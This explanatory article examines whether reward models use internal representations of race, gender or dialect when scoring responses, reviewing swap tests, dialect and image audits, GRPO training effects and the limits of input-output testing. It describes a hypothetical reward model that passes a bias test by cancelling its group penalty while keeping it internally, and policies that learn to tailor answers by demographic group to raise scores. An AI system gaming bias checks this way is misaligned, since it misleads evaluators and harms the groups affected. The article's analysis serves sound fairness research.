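# Testing whether reward models use protected attributes internally when they score responses

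## Reward models and the question of an internal route

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores to train language models because human raters cannot grade every response that a training run produces. The language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce responses that earn high scores, so a flaw in the reward model can pass into the system people end up using.

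One possible flaw concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or disability on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Several research groups have changed a few words that signal a person's race or gender and found that a reward model's score changed. Because these results cover only inputs and outputs, they don't show how the network produced the change. It might infer that the person is a woman and score accordingly, or it might respond to the word itself or to something else that changed with it.

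### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts from comparisons. A labeller, either a person or another AI system, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training method from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the preferred response, y₂ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score. The model then sets the chance that a labeller prefers y₁ at

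P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) as small as possible on average. This pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and the push is strongest where the network has the order wrong.

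Labellers record which response they prefer but not why. The reward model can therefore learn to raise the score for anything that separates preferred from rejected responses across the dataset, including things no labeller would defend. The formula also uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not share a scale, which complicates any test that changes the prompt.

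Developers use the finished scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. GRPO, one widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Rejection sampling is a simpler method in which the developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tunes on the best-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling gives the user the highest-scoring response without any fine-tuning. Reward models can also label data for other training methods. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used them to score five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models to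 favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

Some developers instead prompt a general language model to judge responses and write out a verdict. These judges have no single layer that produces a score, so the network description below does not apply to them.

### How the network arrives at the number

Most reward models are converted language models built on the transformer architecture. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Any number or vector the network computes is called an activation.

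In a language model, a final layer turns the last vector into a prediction of the next token. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the conversion: its developers took that layer out and put in a projection that outputs a single number. This projection is the reward head. It takes h, the residual stream at the last token, and computes

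r = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant, both fixed once training ends. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied this view to an openly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in which h has 4,096 entries and 32 layers contribute to it. Because h is a sum of what the layers added, the score is a sum too, with one term for the original token vector, one for each attention part and one for each MLP.

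Searching that sum for a term that carries gender can be misleading. The sum is accurate, but later layers compute from the output of earlier layers, so changing an early term also changes many later ones. Nadaf found that a component's share of the score did not predict how far the score moved when he swapped that component's activations.

The reward head takes its input at the last token, which may be hundreds of positions after a word such as "woman" near the start of a prompt. The word can affect the score only if attention carries information forward from its position. That information might be a general variable for the person's gender, which "she", "mother" or a first name would have set just as well. It might instead be specific to the word "woman" and the contexts in which it appeared in the training data. Or it might be less directly related to gender, such as an estimate of how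 much reassurance the request calls for. The internal route is the chain of activations from the word to the score.

### Where a protected attribute can enter

The prompt may describe the user or someone the user is asking on behalf of. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of prompts that differ only in "black" and "white" or "female" and "male", and selected those where the difference should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. They scored identical responses under both versions with a newer Skywork reward model. On average, a response scored about 0.24 points higher under the white or male prompt.

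That average shift does no harm under GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt. But Demir and colleagues also found a harmful effect. A response scored higher with the prompt it was written for than with the other version, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO therefore rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the group named in the prompt. In their training runs, answers to the two versions had nearly the same scores at first, but the scores then diverged.

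A protected attribute can also belong to a person whom the response describes, such as an engineer in a short story. The clearest evidence for this case comes from models that score images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the person depicted predict the scores of image reward models, in a pattern that follows real-world demographics more than image quality. Anyone who uses those scores to select outputs or training images is therefore also filtering by demographic group. This finding does not establish whether text reward models behave the same way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines text reward models using the groups from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, which include religion, age and disability as well as race and gender.

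The wording of the scored text can also signal who wrote it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts and responses in 1,843 test items from White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate at picking the preferred response on the rewritten items, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

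Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used a blunter signal. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical responses. A reward model that they had trained on a Reddit legal-advice forum favoured the "woman" version about 90% of the time. (Their models saw both responses side by side, where most reward models see one at a time.)

One experiment found higher scores for male prompts, and another found higher scores for responses with a female self-description. The experiments also used different models and training data, so the contrast cannot be attributed solely to whether gender appeared in the prompt or the response. Still, a bias measured in one may not have the same direction in the other.

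### Attribute, cue and representation

The attribute is a characteristic or social classification of a person. The cue is the wording that signals the attribute, such as a name, a pronoun, a self-description, or a feature of dialect. The representation, if there is one, is a pattern in the network's activations that differs between groups but stays much the same whichever cue signals the attribute.

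An experimenter who edits text can change only the cue. The standard tool is a counterfactual pair, two texts meant to differ only in the cue, but changing the cue usually changes something else too. Kumar and colleagues encountered this problem with a dataset of machine-written responses from the AI company Anthropic. Reward models trained on it scored responses with no prefix above those with either gender prefix. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because a human self-description looks unnatural in a machine's answer. If so, a lower score after "I am a woman." could have little to do with women. Comparing "woman" with "man" removes most of that problem, since both sentences are equally out of place.

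Dialect is harder, because no equally odd alternative is available. Mire and colleagues produced their main test items with translation rules, and in an earlier validation of some of those rules, readers rated the output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on the machine-translated responses, but only six did on pairs written by people. The human-written pairs had no prompt, which may account for part of the gap, but some of the apparent penalty on dialect is probably a penalty on awkward text. Image pairs have the same weakness. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that its pairs sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

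A reward model could clearly represent a person's gender and still compute a score that does not depend on it. A network trained on ordinary prose is likely to track gender, if only because this helps it get pronouns right. Finding gender in the activations is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is also hard to tell from a biased score alone whether the network represents gender as such.

### What exactly is in question

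There are three questions to answer. Does changing the cue change the score? Does the change reach the score through a representation of the protected attribute? Would the score stay the same if that representation were held fixed while the cue changed?

A reward model's score can change when a name changes, even if the model doesn't use an internal representation of ethnicity. Suppose the tokenizer splits a rare first name into four fragments but keeps a common one whole. The score might shift because the text has become slightly odd. The representation might also account for half of a shift, in which case holding it fixed would shrink the effect without removing it.

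Shinoda and colleagues have tried the step of holding an attribute fixed in reward models, but for style rather than demographics. For each of five surface features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, they found the neurons (single activations inside the network) that correlated most strongly with it. They then set those neurons to fixed median values while the model scored new responses, as if all the responses were alike in these features.

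The results for length were modest. In one reward model, freezing the neurons raised accuracy from 77.93% to 78.02% on test pairs where the better response was the shorter one, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.12%. Length may affect the score mostly through other neurons, or the network may have compensated for the frozen ones. If the score still changes with length after the neurons are frozen, either explanation is possible, and a test on race or gender would have the same ambiguity.

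The choice of repair depends on how cues affect the score. If many cues feed one shared variable for gender, and the score depends on that variable, then neutralising it should also protect against cues that nobody tested. If each cue works through its own association, neutralising the shared variable will do little, and changing the training data is probably the better remedy. Kumar and colleagues have some evidence on where the associations come from. The language models they started with leaned in different directions on race and gender, but leaned in similar directions after training on the same kind of preference data.

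Their own fix was to change the training data. They made three copies of each example, attached random pairs of prefixes to the responses and kept the original preference labels, so that the prefixes no longer predicted which response was preferred. This greatly reduced the effect of the prefixes on accuracy. Training on race prefixes also made models more robust to gender prefixes, and vice versa, though less so than training on the prefixes used in the test.

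This partial transfer is consistent with race and gender cues sharing part of an internal route. It is equally consistent with the model having learned to discount any opening sentence of the form "I am …", in which case the model might be as biased as before when the cue is a first name or a pronoun. More tests with similar prefixes would not distinguish between the two explanations.

Statisticians call the missing property identification. A quantity is identified when the available data, interventions and stated assumptions fix its value. Suppose a traveller steps on a bathroom scale holding a suitcase, and the scale shows 90 kilograms. This identifies the combined weight but not the weight of the suitcase, because the traveller could weigh 70 kilograms and the suitcase 20, or 75 and 15. Repeating the same weighing would not help. Weighing the traveller without the suitcase would settle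 it, and so would assuming that the traveller still weighs 70 kilograms, as they did last week, provided that assumption is true.

A well-made counterfactual pair measures the total change in a reward model's score when a cue to race or gender changes, but not how much of that change passes through an internal representation of race or gender. Scoring more pairs makes the estimate of the total more precise but still leaves that share undetermined. Determining it requires either intervening on the model's activations or defending an assumption strong enough to rule out other ways of dividing the total.

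## What tests on inputs and outputs show

### Identical replies with different opening sentences

Kumar and colleagues ran their most detailed test on a reward model they built from Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta. They trained it on pairs of replies from the Reddit legal-advice forum and counted the reply with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one. The model agreed with the upvotes on 79% of test pairs.

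They then measured the effect of an opening sentence in two ways. For auto-influence, they made two copies of one reply, put a different prefix in front of each, and recorded which copy the model ranked higher. Write w(p₁, p₂) for the share of replies where the copy with prefix p₁ won. A model with no leaning either way would give 0.5, so auto-influence is the size of

ω = w(p₁, p₂) − 0.5.

For cross-influence, they took two different replies, put p₁ on the better one and p₂ on the worse one, and checked how often the model still chose the better reply. Write acc for that share and ∅ for no prefix. Cross-influence is the size of

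α = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(∅, ∅).

Auto-influence shows whether a prefix can tip a comparison between equals, and cross-influence shows whether it can outweigh a difference in quality. The legal-advice model gave these results, where "woman" stands for the prefix "I am a woman." and so on:

| Prefixes compared | First prefix wins on identical replies | Accuracy change with the first prefix on the worse reply | Accuracy change with the first prefix on the better reply |
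|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" and none | 98.8% | −18.0 points | +9.0 points |
| "man" and none | 93.0% | −3.7 points | +1.6 points |
| "woman" and "man" | 90.5% | −9.2 points | +5.8 points |
| "black" and none | 99.4% | −15.2 points | +8.0 points |
| "white" and none | 90.6% | −4.7 points | +0.8 points |
| "black" and "white" | 79.4% | −10.2 points | +7.2 points |

The win rates don't measure how much a prefix changes the score. A prefix that added a hundredth of a point to every reply would win 100% of the time. A model could also favour "woman" strongly on half the replies and "man" strongly on the other half, and its win rate would be 50%. The accuracy figures are a better guide to the size of the effect, because a prefix changes the ranking only if its effect exceeds the quality gap between the replies. "I am a man." beats no prefix 93% of the time, but placing it on the worse reply lowers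 accuracy by less than four points, compared with 18 points for "I am a woman."

Every prefix in the table also gives higher accuracy than no prefix, so some of the effect does not depend on which group the prefix names. Perhaps replies that open with a self-description ("I am a lawyer") did well on a legal forum. Kumar and colleagues did not test a neutral prefix such as "I am a cyclist", which would have shown how much any self-description raises accuracy. Comparing "woman" with "man" avoids this problem, and accuracy still differs by several points, in either direction.

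The effect also appears with language models other than Llama 2. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models from seven different language models on the same forum, and the average size of ω for gender ranged from 0.36 to 0.48, where 0.5 is the maximum. For a Llama 2 model trained on a different Reddit forum, adding "man" to the better reply and "woman" to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, which is worse than guessing. The direction of the effect depends on the training data, however, as models trained on Reddit tended to favour "black" over "white", while those trained on Anthropic's machine-written responses tended to do the reverse.

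### A dialect penalty that depends on the test

Mire and colleagues' machine-translated texts came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Their human-written pairs were mostly social media posts with mainstream equivalents.

All 17 models preferred mainstream English on the machine-translated set, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03. These are values of Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On the human-written set, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language.

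Not all 17 are reward models of the kind that ends in a reward head. Five are language models that developers tuned directly on preference data, with a method known as DPO. Their score for a response y to a prompt x is a comparison of probabilities,

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the tuned model and π_ref the model before tuning. Three of these five account for the three strongest preferences for African American Language on human-written text. Among the 12 models with a reward head, five favoured mainstream English, five favoured African American Language and two favoured neither. For reward models in the strict sense, then, the human-written pairs give no overall direction at all.

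The contrast could come from the missing prompts in the human-written set, or from reward models penalizing clumsy translation more than dialect.

A check that Mire and colleagues ran for a different purpose supports the second explanation. They applied a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the language of different demographic groups. Machine translation raised the average probability of African American Language from 0.06 to 0.10 in the benchmark's responses, compared with a rise from 0.19 to 0.39 in the human-written pairs. The machine-translated set therefore had a much smaller change in dialect but a much larger penalty, the opposite of what one would expect if the scores tracked dialect. This evidence is not conclusive, because the classifier's developers built it from tweets and it may miss dialect features in long, formal answers.

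Results for individual models also differed between translated and human-written text. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest penalty on translated text, at 1.03, but almost none on human-written text, at 0.08. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat appeared the least biased on the translated set but had the strongest preference for mainstream English on the human-written set.

The average four-point fall in accuracy (one to seven points for individual models) needs a similar comparison. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered items from the same benchmark in ways unrelated to demographics. When a language model paraphrased the prompts and responses, an ordinarily trained reward model lost between 5 and 12 points of accuracy, depending on the category of item. The two studies used different models and a different selection of items, so their results can't be subtracted from each other, but rewording alone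 can cause a drop of four points or more. A fairer test would compare the dialect version with a paraphrase that changes the text as much but keeps the original dialect.

This matters less to someone who cares only about the quality of service, because if reward models judge African American Language less accurately, its speakers are worse off whatever the cause. But the evidence for lower accuracy comes from translated text, because the human-written pairs aren't labeled with the response people preferred.

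Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalize a response in African American Language less when the prompt is in the same dialect. All 17 models still scored the mainstream English response higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. For 13 of them, the penalty was slightly smaller than with a mainstream prompt, so most models seem to give a little credit for matching the user's dialect. Training on these scores would still reward a policy for answering in mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American Language.

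### Audits that compare groups without swapping a cue

Swap tests are limited because users rarely state their group, and people from different groups ask different questions. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points this out and therefore compares average scores on text that each group actually wrote. The groups were eight academic fields, with 2,000 expert-written abstracts from each, and all eight reward models tested gave significantly different averages to different fields. An academic field is not a protected attribute, and the prompts differed between groups, so the result is mainly useful as a demonstration of the method. This method also loses the main advantage of a swap test, because physics and economics abstracts differ in nearly everything.

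Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared groups on nine reward models and nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves, talked to language models and rated the responses. For each group, Li and colleagues computed how often the reward model ranked two responses in the same order as the user did. They then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

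Across the nine models, the gaps ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and from 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. This comparison does not show that reward models are several times as biased on religion as on gender. PRISM contains only three Sikh users and five Hindu users, so one or two unusual people can set the highest or lowest value. Religion also has ten groups and gender only three, and the gap between the highest and lowest of ten noisy numbers tends to be larger than the gap among three. The results for ethnicity and location are more reliable. Differences were statistically significant for all nine models on ethnicity and for eight on location, although these tests count response pairs and a single person could supply many pairs.

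A reward model's scores can match some groups' preferences better than others' without the model using any information about the user's group. Black participants in PRISM tended to value creativity more than others did. If a reward model gave creativity little weight, its scores would match their preferences less often, even if nothing in the text revealed their race. This is unfair, and it probably comes from whose preferences went into the training data, but it isn't evidence that the model uses race when it computes a score.

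In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions in at most 50 words, as a member of a given group would, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers in the voice of a non-binary person averaged −6.02, against −5.47 for a woman and −5.57 for a man. Answers in the voice of a non-religious person averaged −6.33, against −7.23 for a Buddhist. The opinions and tone of the answers change along with the group, so the low score for the Buddhist answers may reflect how GPT-4o portrays a Buddhist's views on topics such as internet gambling.

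### Reward models that score images

The most extensive audit with matched examples concerns image reward models, which take a prompt and a picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* used three collections of synthetic images in which the subject's apparent race or gender varies while most other features stay the same. For each reward model, dataset and prompt, its authors fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender) + error.

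The coefficients estimate how much the score changes with race, with gender and with particular combinations of the two.

Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, about 27 on average were occupations. For each job, the models tended to give higher scores to faces of the gender that dominates it in US labour statistics. The effect was weaker in pictures that showed a uniform or a workplace. This looks more like a learned association between jobs and gender than a general preference for men, and the association seems to matter less when the picture contains better clues to the job. The models did favour men somewhat in general, since they scored male faces higher for a substantial number of jobs that women dominate but did not score female faces higher for jobs that men dominate.

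The reward models HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. A fixed bonus for White faces could explain the rankings from HPS and ImageReward but not those from VQAScore, because a fixed bonus would be the same for every prompt. VQAScore must combine information about the face with information about the prompt. Tests on inputs and outputs can therefore rule out some explanations of how a model computes its score.

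The same audit also tested what happens when images are optimized for a higher score. It started from images of people of a known race, used neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", and repeatedly adjusted the image generator's random input to raise the score. Among images that began with a non-White subject, 89% ended with a White one under HPS, 76% under ImageReward and 36% under CLIP, an older model that matches images to text. Lowering the score instead left most non-White subjects non-White. The audit classified race with CLIP's image encoder, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the classifier and the reward model may share some errors. Even so, the changes are much larger than a modest difference in average scores would suggest.

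### Three models that the tests cannot tell apart

A small example proves that studies like these cannot identify an internal route.

Suppose a reward model scores short stories. The cue a is 1 if the main character has a first name typical of one ethnic group and 0 if the name is typical of another. The cue sits in the response, unlike in the Skywork test by Demir and colleagues, where it sat in the prompt. Let q be the quality of the story, which is all that should count. The network may also compute three internal variables:

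- g, which represents the character's ethnic group
- f, which represents how unfamiliar the name is
- s, which responds to particular names that the developers used when they trained the model to be less biased

In the test data, the names from one group are all familiar and those from the other are all unfamiliar, and the unfamiliar names are the ones the developers used. So g = f = s = a for every story in the test. Now take three reward models:

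- Model A scores q − 0.5g.
- Model B also computes g, but scores q − 0.5f.
- Model C scores q − 0.5g + 0.5s.

Replacing g, f and s with a turns both Model A and Model B into q − 0.5a, so they give the same score to every story in the test. Any statistic that depends only on those scores, such as a win rate, an accuracy or a regression coefficient, is therefore the same for both. In the terms that Kumar and colleagues use, the version with a = 1 always loses to its twin, and both models misrank the same pairs. No number of additional stories with the same names could distinguish Model A, which penalises the group, from Model B, which penalises unfamiliar names.

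Model C's score becomes q − 0.5a + 0.5a = q. It passes the test perfectly, as a model with no representation of ethnicity would, even though g lowers its score whenever the cue appears.

The models come apart on stories where the three variables no longer move together:

| Story | g | f | s | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test story with a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | q | q | q |
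| Test story with a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | q − 0.5 | q − 0.5 | q |
| Familiar name, but the story describes the character as a member of the penalised group | 1 | 0 | 0 | q − 0.5 | q | q − 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar name that the developers never used, character from the other group | 0 | 1 | 0 | q | q − 0.5 | q |
| Name that the developers used, but the character is from the other group | 0 | 1 | 1 | q | q − 0.5 | q + 0.5 |

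Model A applies its penalty whenever a cue sets g, even if the cue is a plain description with no unusual name. Model B applies no penalty when the name is familiar, but it does penalize people outside the group who have rare names. Model C is the most misleading. Its bias reappears with cues the developers did not train on, and it gives some characters from the other group a bonus.

Forcing g to 0 as a repair would also affect the models differently. It would remove the gap in Model A and leave Model B unchanged. In Model C, the score would become q + 0.5s, so the model would now favour some names over others, even though it had passed the test before the repair.

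Training against a measured gap could plausibly produce something like Model C. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give similar scores to answers in the voices of different groups, while a second term in the objective kept the weights close to their original values. In the larger model, the average squared difference between paired scores fell from 2.67 to 0.45, and accuracy on ordinary chat items fell from 91.6% to 81.8%. The objective depends only on the scores and the total change in the weights. A network could therefore satisfy it by no longer using the group, by adding a term that cancels the group's effect, or by squeezing all its scores closer together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a model that gives every answer the same score has no gap.

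### Whether behaviour is all that matters

One could argue that if two reward models give the same scores, it makes no difference how they arrive at them, because a policy learns from scores and not from activations.

That is correct if the scores agree on every input the models will ever receive. But a test covers perhaps a few thousand texts, and training can move the policy's responses far from those texts because it keeps changing them in whatever way raises the score. The image experiments show how large these changes can be. A policy that writes stories could raise its score under Model A by replacing characters from the penalised group, and under Model B by keeping the characters but giving them more common names. These results would differ a great deal, and the original test can't be used to predict which will occur.

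The better version of the reply is that researchers should run more varied tests before they open up the network. Often they should. More varied tests can separate Models A and B whenever real text allows group and familiarity to vary independently. A researcher could write stories with all four combinations, familiar and unfamiliar names from each group, and fit

score = β₀ + β_g·group + β_f·unfamiliarity + error.

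If Models A and B are the only candidates, the coefficients distinguish them, because Model A gives β_g = −0.5 and β_f = 0, while Model B gives β_g = 0 and β_f = −0.5. Testing with cues other than names would reveal Model C. Such tests need few resources and work on models whose weights are secret.

Sometimes a test cannot separate the variables because they occur together in natural text. If the grammar, vocabulary and spelling of African American Language are rare in the training data, every authentic sample of the dialect will also be unfamiliar to the reward model. A researcher can add unfamiliar text that isn't in the dialect, but can't add text in the dialect that is familiar to the model. The comparison then depends on the assumption that the model treats both kinds of unfamiliarity alike.

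A researcher also has to think of an alternative before testing it. Testing four combinations of group and familiarity will distinguish A from B, but not A from a fourth model that responds to the number of syllables in a name, unless the names also vary in syllable count. Because f is a variable inside the network, the researcher needs a stand-in for it. Word frequency is a reasonable choice, but if it tracks f poorly, the estimate for group will include some of the effect of f.

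No test of scores can resolve the last case. Suppose that s in Model C equals g on every possible text, not just on certain names. Model C's score is then always q, as it would be for a model that ignores ethnicity. The two models are interchangeable for a developer who never changes the network. But further training on new preference data might weaken the +0.5 term and leave the −0.5 term as it was, and the penalty on the group would then return.

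## Which differences in reward can be compared

An experimenter who intervenes inside a reward model still has to measure the result as a change in score. Because of how developers train these models, some score differences have no fixed meaning. This problem arises when the cue to the protected attribute is in the prompt.

### Why each prompt can have its own zero

Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences within a prompt, it can't detect a constant c(x) added to every score under prompt x, even if each prompt has a different constant:

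[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

No amount of preference data can therefore favour one choice of the constants c(x) over another. A real network computes every score with the same weights, so two prompts that differ in one word will probably get similar constants. But if that word does shift the constant, the loss doesn't correct the shift. The raw gap r(x, y) − r(x′, y) between two versions of a prompt therefore combines the difference in how well the response suits each version with the difference in their constants, c(x) − c(x′).

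Some developers remove this freedom by adding a penalty during training. To make scores comparable across the reward models it combined, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used a penalty proportional to [r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂)]², which pulls the average of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty in a reward model for mathematical reasoning. The penalty fixes the constant only by convention, so two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another would both have scores centred on zero.

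Training on absolute ratings also constrains how scores compare across prompts, because a loss such as (r − rating)² changes when every score under a prompt shifts by the same amount. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on a single scale for all prompts, and the model separated good from bad responses across different prompts better than several Bradley–Terry models did. The Skywork model discussed below uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

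### The comparison that survives

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, and two prompts, x and x′, that differ only in the cue. The constants cancel if we first subtract within each prompt:

D = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)].

Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Prompt | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| x′ | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| x′ with 0.6 added to every score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

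Before the addition, both responses seem to do better under x, y₁ by 0.6 points and y₂ by 0.1. The addition doesn't change the training loss, but it changes those gaps to 0 and −0.5, so y₁ scores the same under both prompts and y₂ scores higher under x′. D is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 both before and after the addition.

D also has a direct interpretation. With a lead of 1.0, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer y₁, and with a lead of 0.5, a 62% chance. Changing the cue has therefore changed the model's prediction, which the training data do constrain.

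D doesn't show whether the cue raised the score of y₁ or lowered that of y₂, and a value of zero for one pair of responses doesn't rule out a large value for another. If a cue raises every response's score by the same amount, D is zero for all pairs.

### Identical answers under two prompts

Demir and colleagues measured both the part that cancels and the part that remains. To produce the identical responses for their test, they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts that don't refer to people, then sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 1,737 prompt pairs. They kept only responses without racial or gendered words that would need swapping, and scored each one with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B under both versions of the prompt.

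The average shifts depended on which version of the prompt the response was originally written for:

| | Race: score under "white" minus score under "black" | Gender: score under "male" minus score under "female" |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Constant part (average of the two rows) | 0.242 | 0.234 |
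| Own-prompt bonus (half the difference) | 0.089 | 0.146 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the average value of D, where y₁ is the response written for the white or male prompt and y₂ is the response written for the other prompt. This average is 0.178 for race and 0.291 for gender. The own-prompt bonus is half the average, because D counts the bonus once for each response.

The constant part is harder to interpret. The white prompt gave the higher score in 69.0% of race comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8% of gender comparisons, so the network does respond to these words and the constant isn't just noise. But a Bradley–Terry model with the opposite constant could fit its training data equally well, so the 0.24 points are poor evidence that the model has learned to value the same advice more when a white or male user receives it.

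The analysis may underestimate the bonus for responses in general, because it left out those that mention race or gender, which are probably the most openly tailored.

### Why GRPO removes only one part

GRPO standardizes the scores within each group of responses to one prompt:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε),

where r̄ is the group's mean score, s its standard deviation and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding 0.24 to every score raises rᵢ and r̄ equally and leaves s alone, so zᵢ does not change.

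An own-prompt bonus doesn't cancel, because responses to the same prompt differ in how closely they fit the demographic group it names. It would cancel too if every response to the prompt received the same bonus. Suppose a plain answer scores 2.0 whether the prompt says "woman" or "man", while a more reassuring answer scores 2.3 under "woman" and 1.9 under "man". GRPO then makes the reassuring answer more likely for women and the plain one more likely for men, though neither prompt asked for reassurance.

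The training runs fit this account. Demir and colleagues measured how far the scores diverged over 1,000 steps. They took responses written for each of two groups, swapped the demographic words in the second set, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Any constant in the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, so it can't explain the divergence.

The policy also got worse on other measures. Its answers scored lower on all four criteria rated by three language models: keeping the same substance, assuming the same ability, staying neutral in tone and avoiding needless remarks about the person's group. Ordinary GRPO also ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test built from yes/no decisions such as loan approvals. The trained policy gave general advice when asked how to help a "white grandma" find a Medicare plan, but for a "black grandma" it called for "culturally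 competent" support and recommended searching for a "Black Medicare navigator".

The problem did not show up on BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, where the bias score on ambiguous questions fell after training, even with ordinary GRPO. The judges' ratings also have weaknesses, since agreement among the three was only fair after correcting for chance. The stronger evidence is that the judges' ratings, the DiscrimEval results and the reward distributions all moved in the same direction.

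It is less certain how much of the change came from the own-prompt bonus. Every run used the same reward model, and the starting policy's fine-tuning data excluded text about people. Some of the tailoring could have been learned in pretraining and returned once the policy was trained on prompts about people. A run with a reward model without this bonus would help separate the two explanations.

### Four attempts at a repair

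Demir and colleagues tried four changes to the training objective, and prompt constants affect them differently.

Response Matching penalizes differences between the policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, rather than differences in reward. The resulting policy did well on forced-choice questions, but in longer answers it inserted short demographic phrases, and its answers to the two prompts then diverged.

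Reward Symmetrization scores each response under its own prompt, scores a word-swapped copy under the other prompt, and averages the two. Every score in the group then includes the same constant, ½[c(x) + c(x′)], which GRPO removes. But the average doesn't penalize a gap between the two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 gets a higher reward than one that scores 5 and 5. The policy trained with this reward used fewer stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of commentary about demographics.

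Reward Expectation Matching penalizes ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores of the policy's answers to the two versions. Because the constant can differ between the two versions, a policy that gave exactly the same answers to both could still have a gap of 0.24. Training would then push it to answer one group worse and the other better.

The last objective, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, compares both sets of answers under one prompt. For prompt x, it penalizes the square of

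E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))],

where E is an average over the policy's answers, y′ is an answer to x′, and τ swaps its demographic words to match x. It does the same under x′. Both terms contain c(x), so it cancels. This policy earned the highest scores from the judges, with a reward on ordinary prompts close to that of plain GRPO.

All four objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. Even with the last one, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points above the swapped answers at the end of training, up from almost no difference at the start. This measure favours the last objective, which trains on nearly the same quantity. When the training data also included prompts where demographics do matter, the DiscrimEval gap ended as large as under ordinary GRPO. The policy also answered fewer questions correctly where different treatment was warranted.

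### When the constant still matters

The constant is harmless only when every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. According to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), it doesn't affect pairwise comparisons or best-of-N selection, but it can change which responses are selected when keeping the top fraction of responses from many prompts or accepting every response above a fixed threshold.

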